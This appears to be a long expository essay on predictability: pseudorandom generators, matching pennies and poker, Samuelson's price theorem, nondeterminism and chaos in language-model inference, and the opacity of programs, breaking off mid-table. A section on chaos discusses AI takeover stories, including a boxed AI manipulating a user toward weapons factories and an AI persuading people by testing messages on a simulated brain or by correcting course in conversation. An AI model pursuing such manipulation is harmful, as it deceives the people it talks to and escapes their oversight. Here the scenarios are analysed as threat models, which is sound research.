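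Eagle's later essay *Probability and Randomness* separates a random process from a random product. A random process can give an orderly result, as when a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Or suppose someone repeatedly rolls two dice and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The process is pure chance, but the record is nearly all zeros, and a person who always bet on 0 would win 35 times in 36. Randomness therefore needn't leave a forecaster very unsure. A disorderly sequence can also come from a process with no chance in it.

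### Fixed rules that look random

A pseudorandom generator is a rule that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks patternless. A very small one multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. A traveller who turns left when the number is below 8 and right otherwise would go left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right, right, right. The observer on the hill could easily think he was tossing a coin, but anyone who knows the rule and the seed can list his turns before he sets out.

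This generator is poor because its numbers alternate between even and odd and repeat after 16 steps. The patterns in serious generators are much harder to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* cites the Mersenne Twister, which repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, a number with about 6,000 digits. It adds that simple generators may take their seed from the computer's clock.

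A generator of this kind was the source of a cryptography puzzle that lasted more than 25 years. In 2000, NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used to make digital signatures. Each curve came from a long seed number, and the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that an NSA employee had taken a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and put it through a scrambling function. Anthropic and its AI model, Claude, found that the seeds came from timestamps.

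Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the procedure. The NSA's program had started drand48, an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, from the clock in 1997–98, taken its output 20 bytes at a time, and thrown away any seed that gave an unsuitable curve. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, which is still unexplained.

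A twenty-byte seed has 160 bits, so someone who saw no pattern in it would have had to spread her probability over 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Someone who knows the generator and the two years in which it could have started is mainly unsure of the starting second. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so her uncertainty is only about 26 bits, plus a little for the discarded candidates.

The starting second may have been chosen by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this case, in which chance picks the seed and a fixed rule determines everything else. Only the seed is then random, and a predictor who learns it needs no other information.

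Eagle rejects a deep division between pseudorandom and truly random sequences. He calls both random because, if the people in an experiment can't predict the order of the treatments, the statistics work equally well whether the order came from dice or a program. That is reasonable for designing experiments, where the experimenter knows roughly who the predictors are, but riskier for a forecast that has to hold against cleverer predictors, because one of them may work out the program's rule.

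The equal-predictor test distinguishes calculation from chance, but it doesn't show whether the calculation serves a goal. An equal predictor who knows the rule and seed of the traveller's generator can predict his every turn, so the turns aren't random. But the traveller isn't planning either, and he will almost certainly walk into a dead end. To find out whether choices serve a goal, you have to look at where they lead.

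### When the best plan includes chance

In matching pennies, you and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails and then show your coins. You win a penny from them if the coins match and lose one if they differ.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| You show heads | You win 1 | You lose 1 |
| You show tails | You lose 1 | You win 1 |

Suppose you show heads with probability *p* and your opponent shows heads with probability *q*, independently. You match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and otherwise you differ. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives your average winnings per round:

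(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If you toss your coin fairly, *p* is ½, so the first bracket is zero and the whole product is zero whatever *q* is. You will break even on average whether your opponent is a child who always shows heads or a superintelligence that has studied your last 10,000 rounds, as long as they can't see or influence the toss before choosing.

A clever opponent can exploit any departure from the even mix. If you show heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can always show tails, and you will lose 0.2 pennies per round on average. At 75%, you will lose 0.5. The even mix protects you from this, but it also stops you from exploiting anyone else. Against the child who always shows heads, you could win every round by always showing heads too.

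Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) describes the same game as a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. If the kicker has gone right three times, the goalkeeper might expect right again. But the kicker may expect that and go left, the goalkeeper may expect that too, and so on indefinitely. The only equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to choose sides at random with equal probability. Icard notes that randomising is especially attractive to someone who fears that their opponent is shrewder.

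He also presents an objection from Bayesian decision theory, in which people assign probabilities to whatever they are unsure of and choose the action with the best average result. A kicker who thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive left should shoot right. If he thinks both sides are equally likely, tossing a coin is only as good as picking a side. The formula for pennies gives the same answer, since for any *q* other than ½ your winnings are highest when *p* is 0 or 1. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, also finds it hard to justify choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences. Icard replies that a randomising device provably helps an agent with limited memory, even one that is otherwise ideal.

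The dispute is about whether a rational player has a reason to toss the coin, and doesn't affect the odds once she has tossed it. An equally capable opponent, or a vastly more capable one, can work out that she will mix evenly but will still be wrong about half her choices. Here, unlike in chess, a player's greater intelligence gives an observer no reason to expect that player to win.

Poker combines the two kinds of unpredictability. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, all the cards are out, and you bet $100, either because you have the best hand or as a bluff. Your opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of your bets are bluffs, she wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 the other two times, so calling earns her nothing on average, the same as folding. If you never bluff, she can safely fold every time. If half your bets are bluffs, calling earns her $50 on average.

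A good player therefore has to bluff at the right rate without following a pattern. Finding the right rate takes skill, because real poker has a huge number of situations and each needs its own rate. A much better player will usually come out ahead over a long session, and an observer can predict this without knowing which bets are bluffs. A second expert could work out the rates too, but if the player left the decision to a random draw, the expert couldn't tell whether she would bluff this time, even after seeing her cards.

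### Why well-anticipated prices move unpredictably

Financial markets are full of planners, yet market prices look much like the output of a random process. The economist Paul Samuelson offered an explanation in his 1965 paper *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He considered futures contracts, which fix today the price of something to be delivered later, and assumed that traders price a contract at the average of what they think the goods might be worth on the delivery date.

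Suppose a contract for wheat will be worth $80 after a good harvest and $120 after a bad one. Traders think the two harvests are equally likely, so the contract costs $100 today. Tomorrow's weather report is equally likely to be wet or dry. A wet report would raise the chance of a good harvest to 80% and lower the price to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 120, or $88. A dry one would cut that chance to 20% and raise the price to $112. The average of $88 and $112 is $100, today's price. If traders already knew that the report would be dry, they would buy today until the price reached $112, and it would not rise when the report came out.

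The same reasoning applies to regular patterns. Wheat may be cheaper after every harvest, but the contract price already allows for this. Samuelson's result still leaves something to predict. In the example, everyone knows that the price will move by $12, but not in which direction. Samuelson also cautioned that his theorem doesn't prove that real markets work well.

Tomorrow's price looks random by the equal-predictor test, because it will surprise a trader who is as skilled and well informed as the rest. But someone with a better way of forecasting the weather would be less surprised and could make money until her own trades moved the price, whereas nobody could gain such an advantage in betting on a fair coin toss. The traders are surprised by news, meaning facts that none of them had yet, and a better predictor might foresee some of it. Adding cleverer traders makes the next price change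 harder to foresee, because they leave less information unused. By planning, each trader removes opportunities that the others might have exploited, whereas a chess champion plans against a weaker opponent and wins.

### Where chance enters a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one of these tokens, usually with a pseudorandom generator, in a step called sampling.

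A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at temperature 0.5 and only twice as likely at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token.

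A model at temperature 0 should therefore always give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced the problem to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. A machine that kept only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

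Thinking Machines points out that the calculations a model needs to produce an answer rarely depend on which part of a graphics chip finishes first, and that a chip can multiply the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. A popular explanation for the varying answers had been that the chip does many additions at once, and their order depends on which part finishes first. Simon Willison, in a post also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, says he had been led to believe this himself.

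The same prompt can produce different texts because of other people's requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can handle whole sums by itself. When it is small, the software may split a sum between several parts to keep them all in use, which changes how the numbers are grouped and rounded. A slight change in rounding can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. The model then continues from a different word, and the texts can drift apart.

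The researchers measured the effect with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 versions therefore came from the group of 992, whose answers must have split later.

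They then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were the same. The modified software runs more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

The variation at temperature 0 was not fully random by the equal-predictor test, because someone who knew exactly which requests the server was handling together could have reproduced each answer. An ordinary user can't know this, so the server's load is effectively random to her. A different answer also doesn't always mean a different result. One version gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and the other as New York City, and both were right because Queens is in New York City.

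### Running the same model twice

Once the fix is in place, a person who has seen the model's answer to a prompt knows what it will say to the same prompt tomorrow, because she has already run it. Eagle dismisses a similar shortcut, in which someone sets up a system to act out its own future, as "prediction by cheating". He wants a prediction to be a reasoned judgement about behaviour the predictor hasn't yet seen.

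An engineer with a copy of a model can usefully run it in isolation, read what it does and decide whether to let the original act. But she has to give the copy exactly the input that the original will receive, and she can't know all of that in advance if the model will be talking to customers or searching the web. When the input changes, she has to run the copy again. A chess program without any random element has the same limitation. If you find a way to beat it, you can win again by repeating your moves, but you still can't predict what it will play in a new position. Removing random variation makes a model repeatable, but it doesn't let people work out a more capable model's choices for themselves.

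Suppose a language model walks the path with ten forks, and at temperature 1 it assigns 95% probability to the right branch at each fork. Like the planner with 95% accuracy, it will reach the end on about 60% of its attempts. At temperature 0, with the fix, it always takes the more probable branch, so it always reaches the end. Removing the randomness raises the observer's forecast of success from about 60% to 100%, but doesn't help her predict which turns the model will take.

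Setting the temperature to 0 can also make the model succeed less often. If the model is mistaken about one fork and gives the right branch only a 40% probability, it will succeed on about 25% of its attempts at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it will take the same wrong branch every time.

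## How does it differ from chaos?

A machine with no randomness repeats itself exactly if it starts from exactly the same state. Outside a computer, nobody can measure a starting state exactly, so a forecaster also needs to know whether her small errors will grow. If she misjudges the position of a parked car by a centimetre, she will still be a centimetre out tomorrow, but a slight error about the wind over the Atlantic may lead her to forecast a storm in the wrong country two weeks later.

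Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the textbook description of chaos. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after *t* steps the distance between them is about

δ₀ × e^(λ*t*)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences between two runs grow. If it is negative, the differences shrink. A positive value is the usual sign of chaos, but it isn't enough by itself. Two savings accounts that start a penny apart and earn the same interest also drift apart exponentially, yet both are easy to predict. A chaotic system also stays within a limited range and never settles into a repeating pattern, so a small error soon grows as large as the range allows and makes the forecast useless.

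Setting the distance equal to the largest error you can tolerate, and solving for the time, gives the prediction horizon:

horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Because prediction time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, however good the instruments already are.

### Thirty-three steps

The map *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. These two runs start a thousandth apart:

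| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap doubles at each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. At step 3, though, it shrinks to about 0.001, because the map is nearly flat around *x* = ½. At the average rate, an error of 0.001 should fill the whole range after log₂ 1,000, or about ten, steps.

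With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, the horizon is log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise would reduce the error to 10⁻¹³ and extend the horizon to about 43 steps. Another thousandfold improvement would add about ten more.

A change of variable shows why. If you write *x* as sin²(πθ), the next value is sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ. The whole-number part of θ doesn't affect *x*. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step moves the first digit after the point into the whole-number part, where it no longer matters. If you know only the first 33 binary digits after the point, they are all gone after 33 steps, and *x* then depends on digits you never measured.

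More thought cannot supply the missing digits of the starting value. A formula gives the value at step 1,000 without going through the steps in between, but it is useless to anyone who knows the starting value to only ten decimal places. A much cleverer forecaster with the same instruments will fail at the same point as the first. By contrast, a weak chess player watching a grandmaster lacks only the analysis.

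Beyond the horizon, the forecaster can't predict this map's value at step 1,000, but she can still give calibrated odds. In the long run, the value is below 0.1 about 20% of the time and above 0.9 another 20%, for nearly every starting number.

Suppose the third traveller on the path with ten forks uses this map, turning left when his number is below one half and right otherwise. If he starts from 0.300, he goes left, right, right, right, left, left, left, right, left, right. If he starts from 0.301, he makes the same turns except at the ninth fork. An observer who knows his rule and measures his starting number to within a thousandth can therefore predict most of his turns. She still expects him to walk into a dead end, because his turns don't depend on which branches are open. She can't predict most of the planner's turns, but she expects it to avoid the dead ends.

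### Errors that shrink

A planner can reach the same end from many starting points because it corrects for whatever has gone wrong. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint uses this property to define an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". It must do so from a broad range of starting points, which he calls the basin, and despite disturbances along the way.

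Imagine a ferry crossing a bay in gusty wind. Each minute, the gusts push it up to 10 metres further off course, and the helmsman removes half of the error that had built up before that minute. If the ferry starts on course, it will never be more than 20 metres off, however long the crossing takes, because at 20 metres the helmsman removes as much error as the wind can add. If it starts a kilometre off course, only about a metre of that error is left after ten minutes. If the error instead doubled each minute, the same gusts could put the ferry more than 10 kilometres off course within ten minutes, even if it started on course.

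The simplest way to put the difference between a planner's results and chaos is that λ is negative in the first case and positive in the second. To forecast where the first ferry will end up, you need to know where the helmsman is heading and how well he steers, but you don't need to know about the gusts.

Flint's definition doesn't require any planning. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim meets it, and Flint points out that mathematicians already use the word "attractor" for a set of states that a system settles into. One objection is that the definition includes things like epidemics and leaves out an agent's ability to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. Chaotic systems can have attractors too. However you disturb the atmosphere over London in July, it will go back to producing July weather. But July weather includes many kinds of days, and the disturbance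 will change which of them London gets. Flint's definition excludes July weather because it requires a "small set" of states, though how small the set has to be is a matter of judgement.

A planner's actions can also be extremely sensitive to small differences, even when its results are not. Suppose a driver can reach the airport equally fast over either of two bridges. A traffic light that changes one second earlier may send her over the other bridge. Halfway through, the two versions of her drive may be miles apart, and someone who measured only that distance might call her driving chaotic. But she arrives at the same terminal at nearly the same time either way. You have to follow both runs to the end to tell whether a small disturbance matters to the result.

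### Rule 30

Some simple programs are hard to predict even if you know exactly how they start. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, studied one called Rule 30 in the 1980s. It works on a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, then in the next row the cell takes its left-hand neighbour's current colour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour.

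Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a growing triangle. Its middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black, and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram argued that the only general way to find out what such a program will do is to run it, a property he called computational irreducibility.

The map and Rule 30 are hard to predict for different reasons. The map has a shortcut formula, but you can't measure its starting number well enough to use it far ahead. With Rule 30, you can know the starting row exactly, because each cell is either black or white. But you still have to work through every row. Rule 30 resembles Deep Blue in this way, since a person could predict Deep Blue's moves only by carrying out the computation.

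But Rule 30 has no goal. A traveller who follows its output, turning left for black and right for white, is no more likely than the coin-tosser to reach the end of the path. If you flip one cell in the starting row, the change spreads through later rows, and the program does nothing to undo it. So being unable to predict a program without running it gives you no reason to expect it to succeed at anything.

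### Chaos inside language models

When the software always takes the most likely token, a language model follows a fixed rule and feeds its output back as input, just as the map does. Small errors can grow as the numbers pass through the model's layers and as one token leads to the next. In 2026 researchers looked for chaos in both processes.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model, then recorded what the last layer produced. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and GPT-OSS-20B on 20. Most of the tiny changes made no difference because rounding erased them, but a few made the output jump. The paper describes three ranges: the smallest changes vanish, somewhat larger ones give results dominated by rounding errors, and larger ones still have the effect you would expect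 from the model's mathematics. Using more precise numbers shifted the boundaries between these ranges but did not remove them.

These jumps were usually too small to affect the text. On average, the most likely token kept nearly all of its lead over the second. To see the choice of token change, the researchers had to alter the numbers representing the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost equally likely. They then tried a grid of further changes, each 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The most likely token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, with no smooth boundary between the two tokens.

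This is chaos in a loose sense, since a model has a fixed number of layers and an error can't keep growing forever. Islam and colleagues also say that rounding explains failure rates of 23% to 31% that others reported for teams of AI agents, but they ran no experiments on teams, so this is a guess.

Jaca and colleagues studied the second place, where one token leads to the next. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its working before it answers, many times on slightly altered versions of the same prompt, always taking the most likely token. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both wrote exactly the same words for a while, and the difference between their internal numbers sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the two texts quickly separated.

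An error in the map grows fairly steadily, but here the error stayed hidden and then jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted the results poorly, so Jaca and colleagues could not get a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference.

They also limited how far back the model could look. With medium-sized limits, the altered prompt moved out of range before it had changed any words, and the two runs stayed identical from then on. An error in the map never disappears like this. A model outputs one whole token at each step, so a difference too small to change the token leaves no trace in the text. It lasts only as long as the model can still look back at the numbers that carry it.

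Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this rounding to whole tokens. His loop averages all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds that average back in after a fixed prompt, so it never chooses a token or makes a random draw. Jones varied the temperature and how far he pushed the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction.

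This loop can be chaotic in the strict sense. At some settings it wanders without repeating, and small differences grow exponentially. At others it repeats itself forever. When one version is decoded into its most likely tokens, it produces "The existence" paragraph after paragraph. In the region he mapped in most detail, about 30% of the settings looked chaotic, and about three-quarters of a random sample of those stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. He found chaos in models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

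Jones then ran each loop twice from the same start, changing only how the computer grouped the loops into batches. This alters the rounding, much as a change in server load does. The most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the step their Lyapunov exponents implied. When he kept the layout of the calculation the same, both runs were identical to the last digit, so the grouping had caused the difference. This test used high-precision numbers. At the lower precision common in practice, nearly all the loops separated within a step or two, including the repeating ones.

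Jones notes that his feedback loop differs from ordinary text generation, in which a model chooses actual tokens and its context grows as it writes. He also tested ordinary generation, on 256 school mathematics problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning in the usual way and always took the top token, changing the batch size altered 2.3% of its final answers. When it fed back averages instead of tokens, the same change altered 21%. The comparison is uneven, because the model solved 89% of the problems in the usual way and at most 30% with averages.

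Three stronger reasoning models, choosing tokens by random draws, changed between 10% and 22% of their answers when the batch layout changed. All 132 changes were on problems where the model ran out of space in at least one of the two runs. In the 477 cases where the model finished both times, the answer was the same, even if the wording differed. The problems that the models finished were probably easier, and one model still changed 17% of its answers on a smaller set when Jones gave it more space to think. But the pattern is more like the drive over two bridges than the map.

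Chaos was also a poor predictor of mistakes. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the prompt would have produced a chaotic loop, but the difference disappeared once Jones controlled for the difficulty of the problems.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) is a November review of about 200 papers. Farid says that researchers have measured the divergence of similar texts, but that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation, which he lists among twelve open problems. Without that exponent, we can't use the horizon formula to calculate how many tokens ahead a model's text is predictable. The jumps that Jaca and colleagues found suggest that a single average rate might not describe the divergence well anyway.

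### Does chaos in the world limit a smarter planner?

A planner has to predict the world around it, and parts of the world are chaotic. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this limits what any mind can do, however intelligent. The paper responds to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to a vast enough intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and the forces acting on it. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real mind could have that information, because every instrument has limited precision and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, errors of that size grow until they affect things we can see.

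Their main example is the weather. After about ten days, they say, a detailed simulation does worse than looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year. A superintelligence could do better than today's forecasters, but because of the logarithm in the horizon formula, further effort would extend its forecasts by less and less.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares pinball with noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, and chess, which machines now play far better than people. According to the page, nobody can plan a pinball shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before returning to the flippers.

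Suppose that each bounce makes an error in the ball's position ten times larger. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to a centimetre after three bounces. An error the width of an atom, which is about 100,000 times smaller, would reach a centimetre after eight.

The page also applies the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with small differences typically growing severalfold in less than a second. If the same is true of the parts of the brain that matter for a decision, even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop behaving like the original, so an AI couldn't manipulate a person by trying thousands of messages on a simulation and sending the one that worked. It is uncertain how much of this applies to whole brains. AI Impacts says that chaos is usually hard to tell from noise in recordings of the entire brain,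 and that some human behaviour is obviously predictable.

The argument works best against stories in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events from a tiny first step. In the page's example, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person she meets. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building weapons that kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every step, and chaos would make at least one of them unpredictable. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous, but notes that few people's worries about AI depend on them.

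Critics of the argument reply that a planner doesn't need to predict everything, because it can choose plans that avoid the unpredictable steps. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where she can control it, and AI Impacts concedes that an AI could do better than a human by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A planner can also correct as it goes. AI Impacts also says that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust what they do every day.

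The path with forks shows how much it helps to correct course along the way. In a version with 30 forks, a gate at each fork closes one of the two branches according to the map *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*). A planner knows this rule and has measured the starting value of *x* to within a thousandth. If it has to write down all its turns before setting out, it can work out roughly the first ten and must guess the other 20, so its chance of getting through is about one in a million. If it can look at each gate on arrival, it will get through every time.

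The second planner needs hardly any intelligence. This supports AI Impacts' point that chaos reduces how much a planner gains from extra intelligence, even when it doesn't stop the planner from succeeding. Observing accurately and being free to change course can matter more than intelligence.

People can carry out plans even if some of their neurons are chaotic. When a friend drives you to the airport, you couldn't predict the firing of those neurons a minute ahead, but you can predict that she will get you there, because she will notice a wrong turn and correct it. For the same reason, a persuader doesn't need to simulate the person she is talking to. A salesman can't predict which words a customer will use, but he can listen to each objection and answer it. Chaos in the brain would make a conversation harder to script in advance, but it would do much less to protect someone who keeps talking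 to a persuader.

A planner can correct errors only if it keeps watching and acts before they grow too large. If someone stops reading an AI's messages for a month, the AI loses its chance to adjust. Other people also correct for disturbances, and may undo what the planner does. Some bets allow no correction. If an AI has to predict today what the weather will be on a particular afternoon two months from now, we shouldn't expect it to do much better than the usual odds for the season, however intelligent it is. So our confidence that a superior planner will get its way depends on whether it can keep making corrections.

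### Is there a low ceiling on forecasting?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay presenting AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that AI can leave humans far behind, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

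This combines two claims: that some error would remain however good the forecaster, and that today's best human forecasters have almost reached that limit. Chaos is a reason to believe only the first. Forecasters' scores alone don't show how close they are to the limit either. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the best possible forecast is always 80%. Someone who says 80% will average 0.16, and someone who always says 60% will average 0.20. If all you know is that the best forecaster so far has scored 0.20, you can't tell whether 0.16 is possible.

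One way to find out is to see whether AI can forecast better than the best people. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on questions whose answers aren't known yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that the best AI systems had probably caught up. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would do now. According to the paper, the results fit a tie better than a win for AI, but AI may yet pull ahead.

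A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better, but it is equally consistent with AI being on course to pull ahead. The test may also have used the wrong questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions about supposedly novel events, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled with a sports database. Such questions are very different from ones about an unexpected war or a disputed election.

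Another analysis, *The copier line*, examined prediction-market questions on which forecasters were given the market's price. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price, and none clearly did better. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could mean that the price was already near the limit, or that it contained information from many traders that no single forecaster had improved on yet.

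Even if there is a low limit on how accurate forecasts can be, a planner can often manage without one. A company that can't tell who will win an election can prepare for both results, and a shop that can't predict the weather can stock umbrellas and sun cream. Preparing for every outcome costs more than preparing for one you know will happen, so the limit does make planning harder. How much harder depends on how many outcomes are possible and how much it costs to prepare for each, and you can't work out either from the accuracy of the best forecast.

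## Would seeing inside the system make it predictable?

Suppose a bank uses a secret program to decide who gets a loan. If a court makes the bank publish the program, most applicants still won't be able to read it. If the program is a large neural network, even the bank's own engineers can look up every number in it but can't explain why it rejected an applicant.

People call a system opaque when it is kept secret, when its users lack expertise, or when even the skilled people who build it have trouble understanding it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) separates the third situation from the first two. A court order can end secrecy, and a programming course helps with lack of expertise, but neither helps the engineers. Creel quotes Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, who attributes the engineers' difficulty to a mismatch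 between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts a vast number of quantities at once, and the scale on which people reason.

Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, defines opacity in a way that fits all three cases (*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, 2008). A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its result. It is essentially opaque to her if no being of her kind could ever know all of this. Humphreys thinks most scientific computing is essentially opaque to people, because it involves more steps than anyone could examine.

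Opacity in this sense depends on the person, much as randomness does in Eagle's account. But opacity is about what she knows of the process, and a process can be opaque to her whether or not she can predict its result.

Creel also distinguishes three things people might know about a program: the general procedure it follows, how its code carries out that procedure, and what happened on a particular run, including the data and the hardware. Knowing one doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Cosmologists discovered coding errors only when they compared the results of two software packages that were supposed to do the same calculation. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could find that out by reading its program.

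The chatbot answers that varied with the server's load are another example. Even someone who understood every number in Qwen3-235B could not have predicted which of the 80 answers it would give without knowing which requests the server was handling together.

### A sealed calculator and an open chess program

You can predict that a pocket calculator will show 391 when you enter 17 × 23, even if its case is glued shut. You don't need to know how its circuits multiply, because you can do the multiplication yourself and calculators have a long record of giving correct answers.

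That record covers only the conditions in which people have used calculators. Suppose a dishonest manufacturer makes one that starts adding a penny to every total on 1 January. It will pass any test you give it in December, and your forecast for January will be wrong. If you opened it and understood the circuits, you could find the trick before January.

The chess program Stockfish is the opposite case. Anyone can download its code. Until 2020, it judged positions using rules people had written, such as how many points a rook is worth and how much to deduct for an exposed king. (Later versions use a small neural network, also public but harder to interpret.) A patient programmer could learn what every part of the older program was for.

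An expert who fully understands Stockfish's code still couldn't look at a complicated position and say where the program would move. Stockfish chooses a move by working through millions of possible positions and comparing them. She knows from the code how it will treat each position it reaches, but she doesn't know what the search will find. Although nothing about the program is hidden from her and she has no more expertise to gain, she can predict its move little better than a club player who has never seen the code.

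### Running a copy

The obvious objection is that she can download Stockfish, set up the same position and see what it plays.

This does predict the move, but Stockfish does the chess analysis, not the programmer. Tournaments forbid players to consult a chess program during a game because anyone who does so can play as well as the program. Arbital's point about Deep Blue therefore still holds, because the predictor, a person with a copy of Stockfish, is as strong at chess as Stockfish.

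The copy also has to run under the same conditions. If Stockfish has three minutes to choose a move, a faster computer will examine more positions in that time and may choose a different one. If it uses several processors, the order in which they exchange results can vary, so even the same computer may choose a different move the second time. The predictor also needs enough computing power to finish in time. On a laptop 100 times slower than the original machine, reproducing three minutes of analysis would take five hours.

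If a company gave you a copy of a program that was scrambled so that you could run it but not read it, you could still predict the program's output as well as you can predict Stockfish's. Creel makes a related point about neural networks. Someone with the input and all the network's parameters could trace each artificial neuron's response and work out how the network would classify a picture, but they still wouldn't know why it reached that answer or how much each neuron had contributed.

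Access to a system can let you predict what it will do without helping you understand it. Understanding a system may not let you predict its next action, as with Stockfish, but it can still improve your forecast in other ways.

### Opening the locked casing

The fourth traveller on the path with ten forks is a machine in a locked casing. Suppose the observer thinks it is equally likely to contain a sensor that picks the right branch 95% of the time or an electronic coin. The sensor would get the machine through about 60% of the time and the coin about 0.1% of the time, so before she opens the casing, she gives the machine roughly a 30% chance of getting through.

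| What the observer finds | Chance that the first turn is left | Chance of reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
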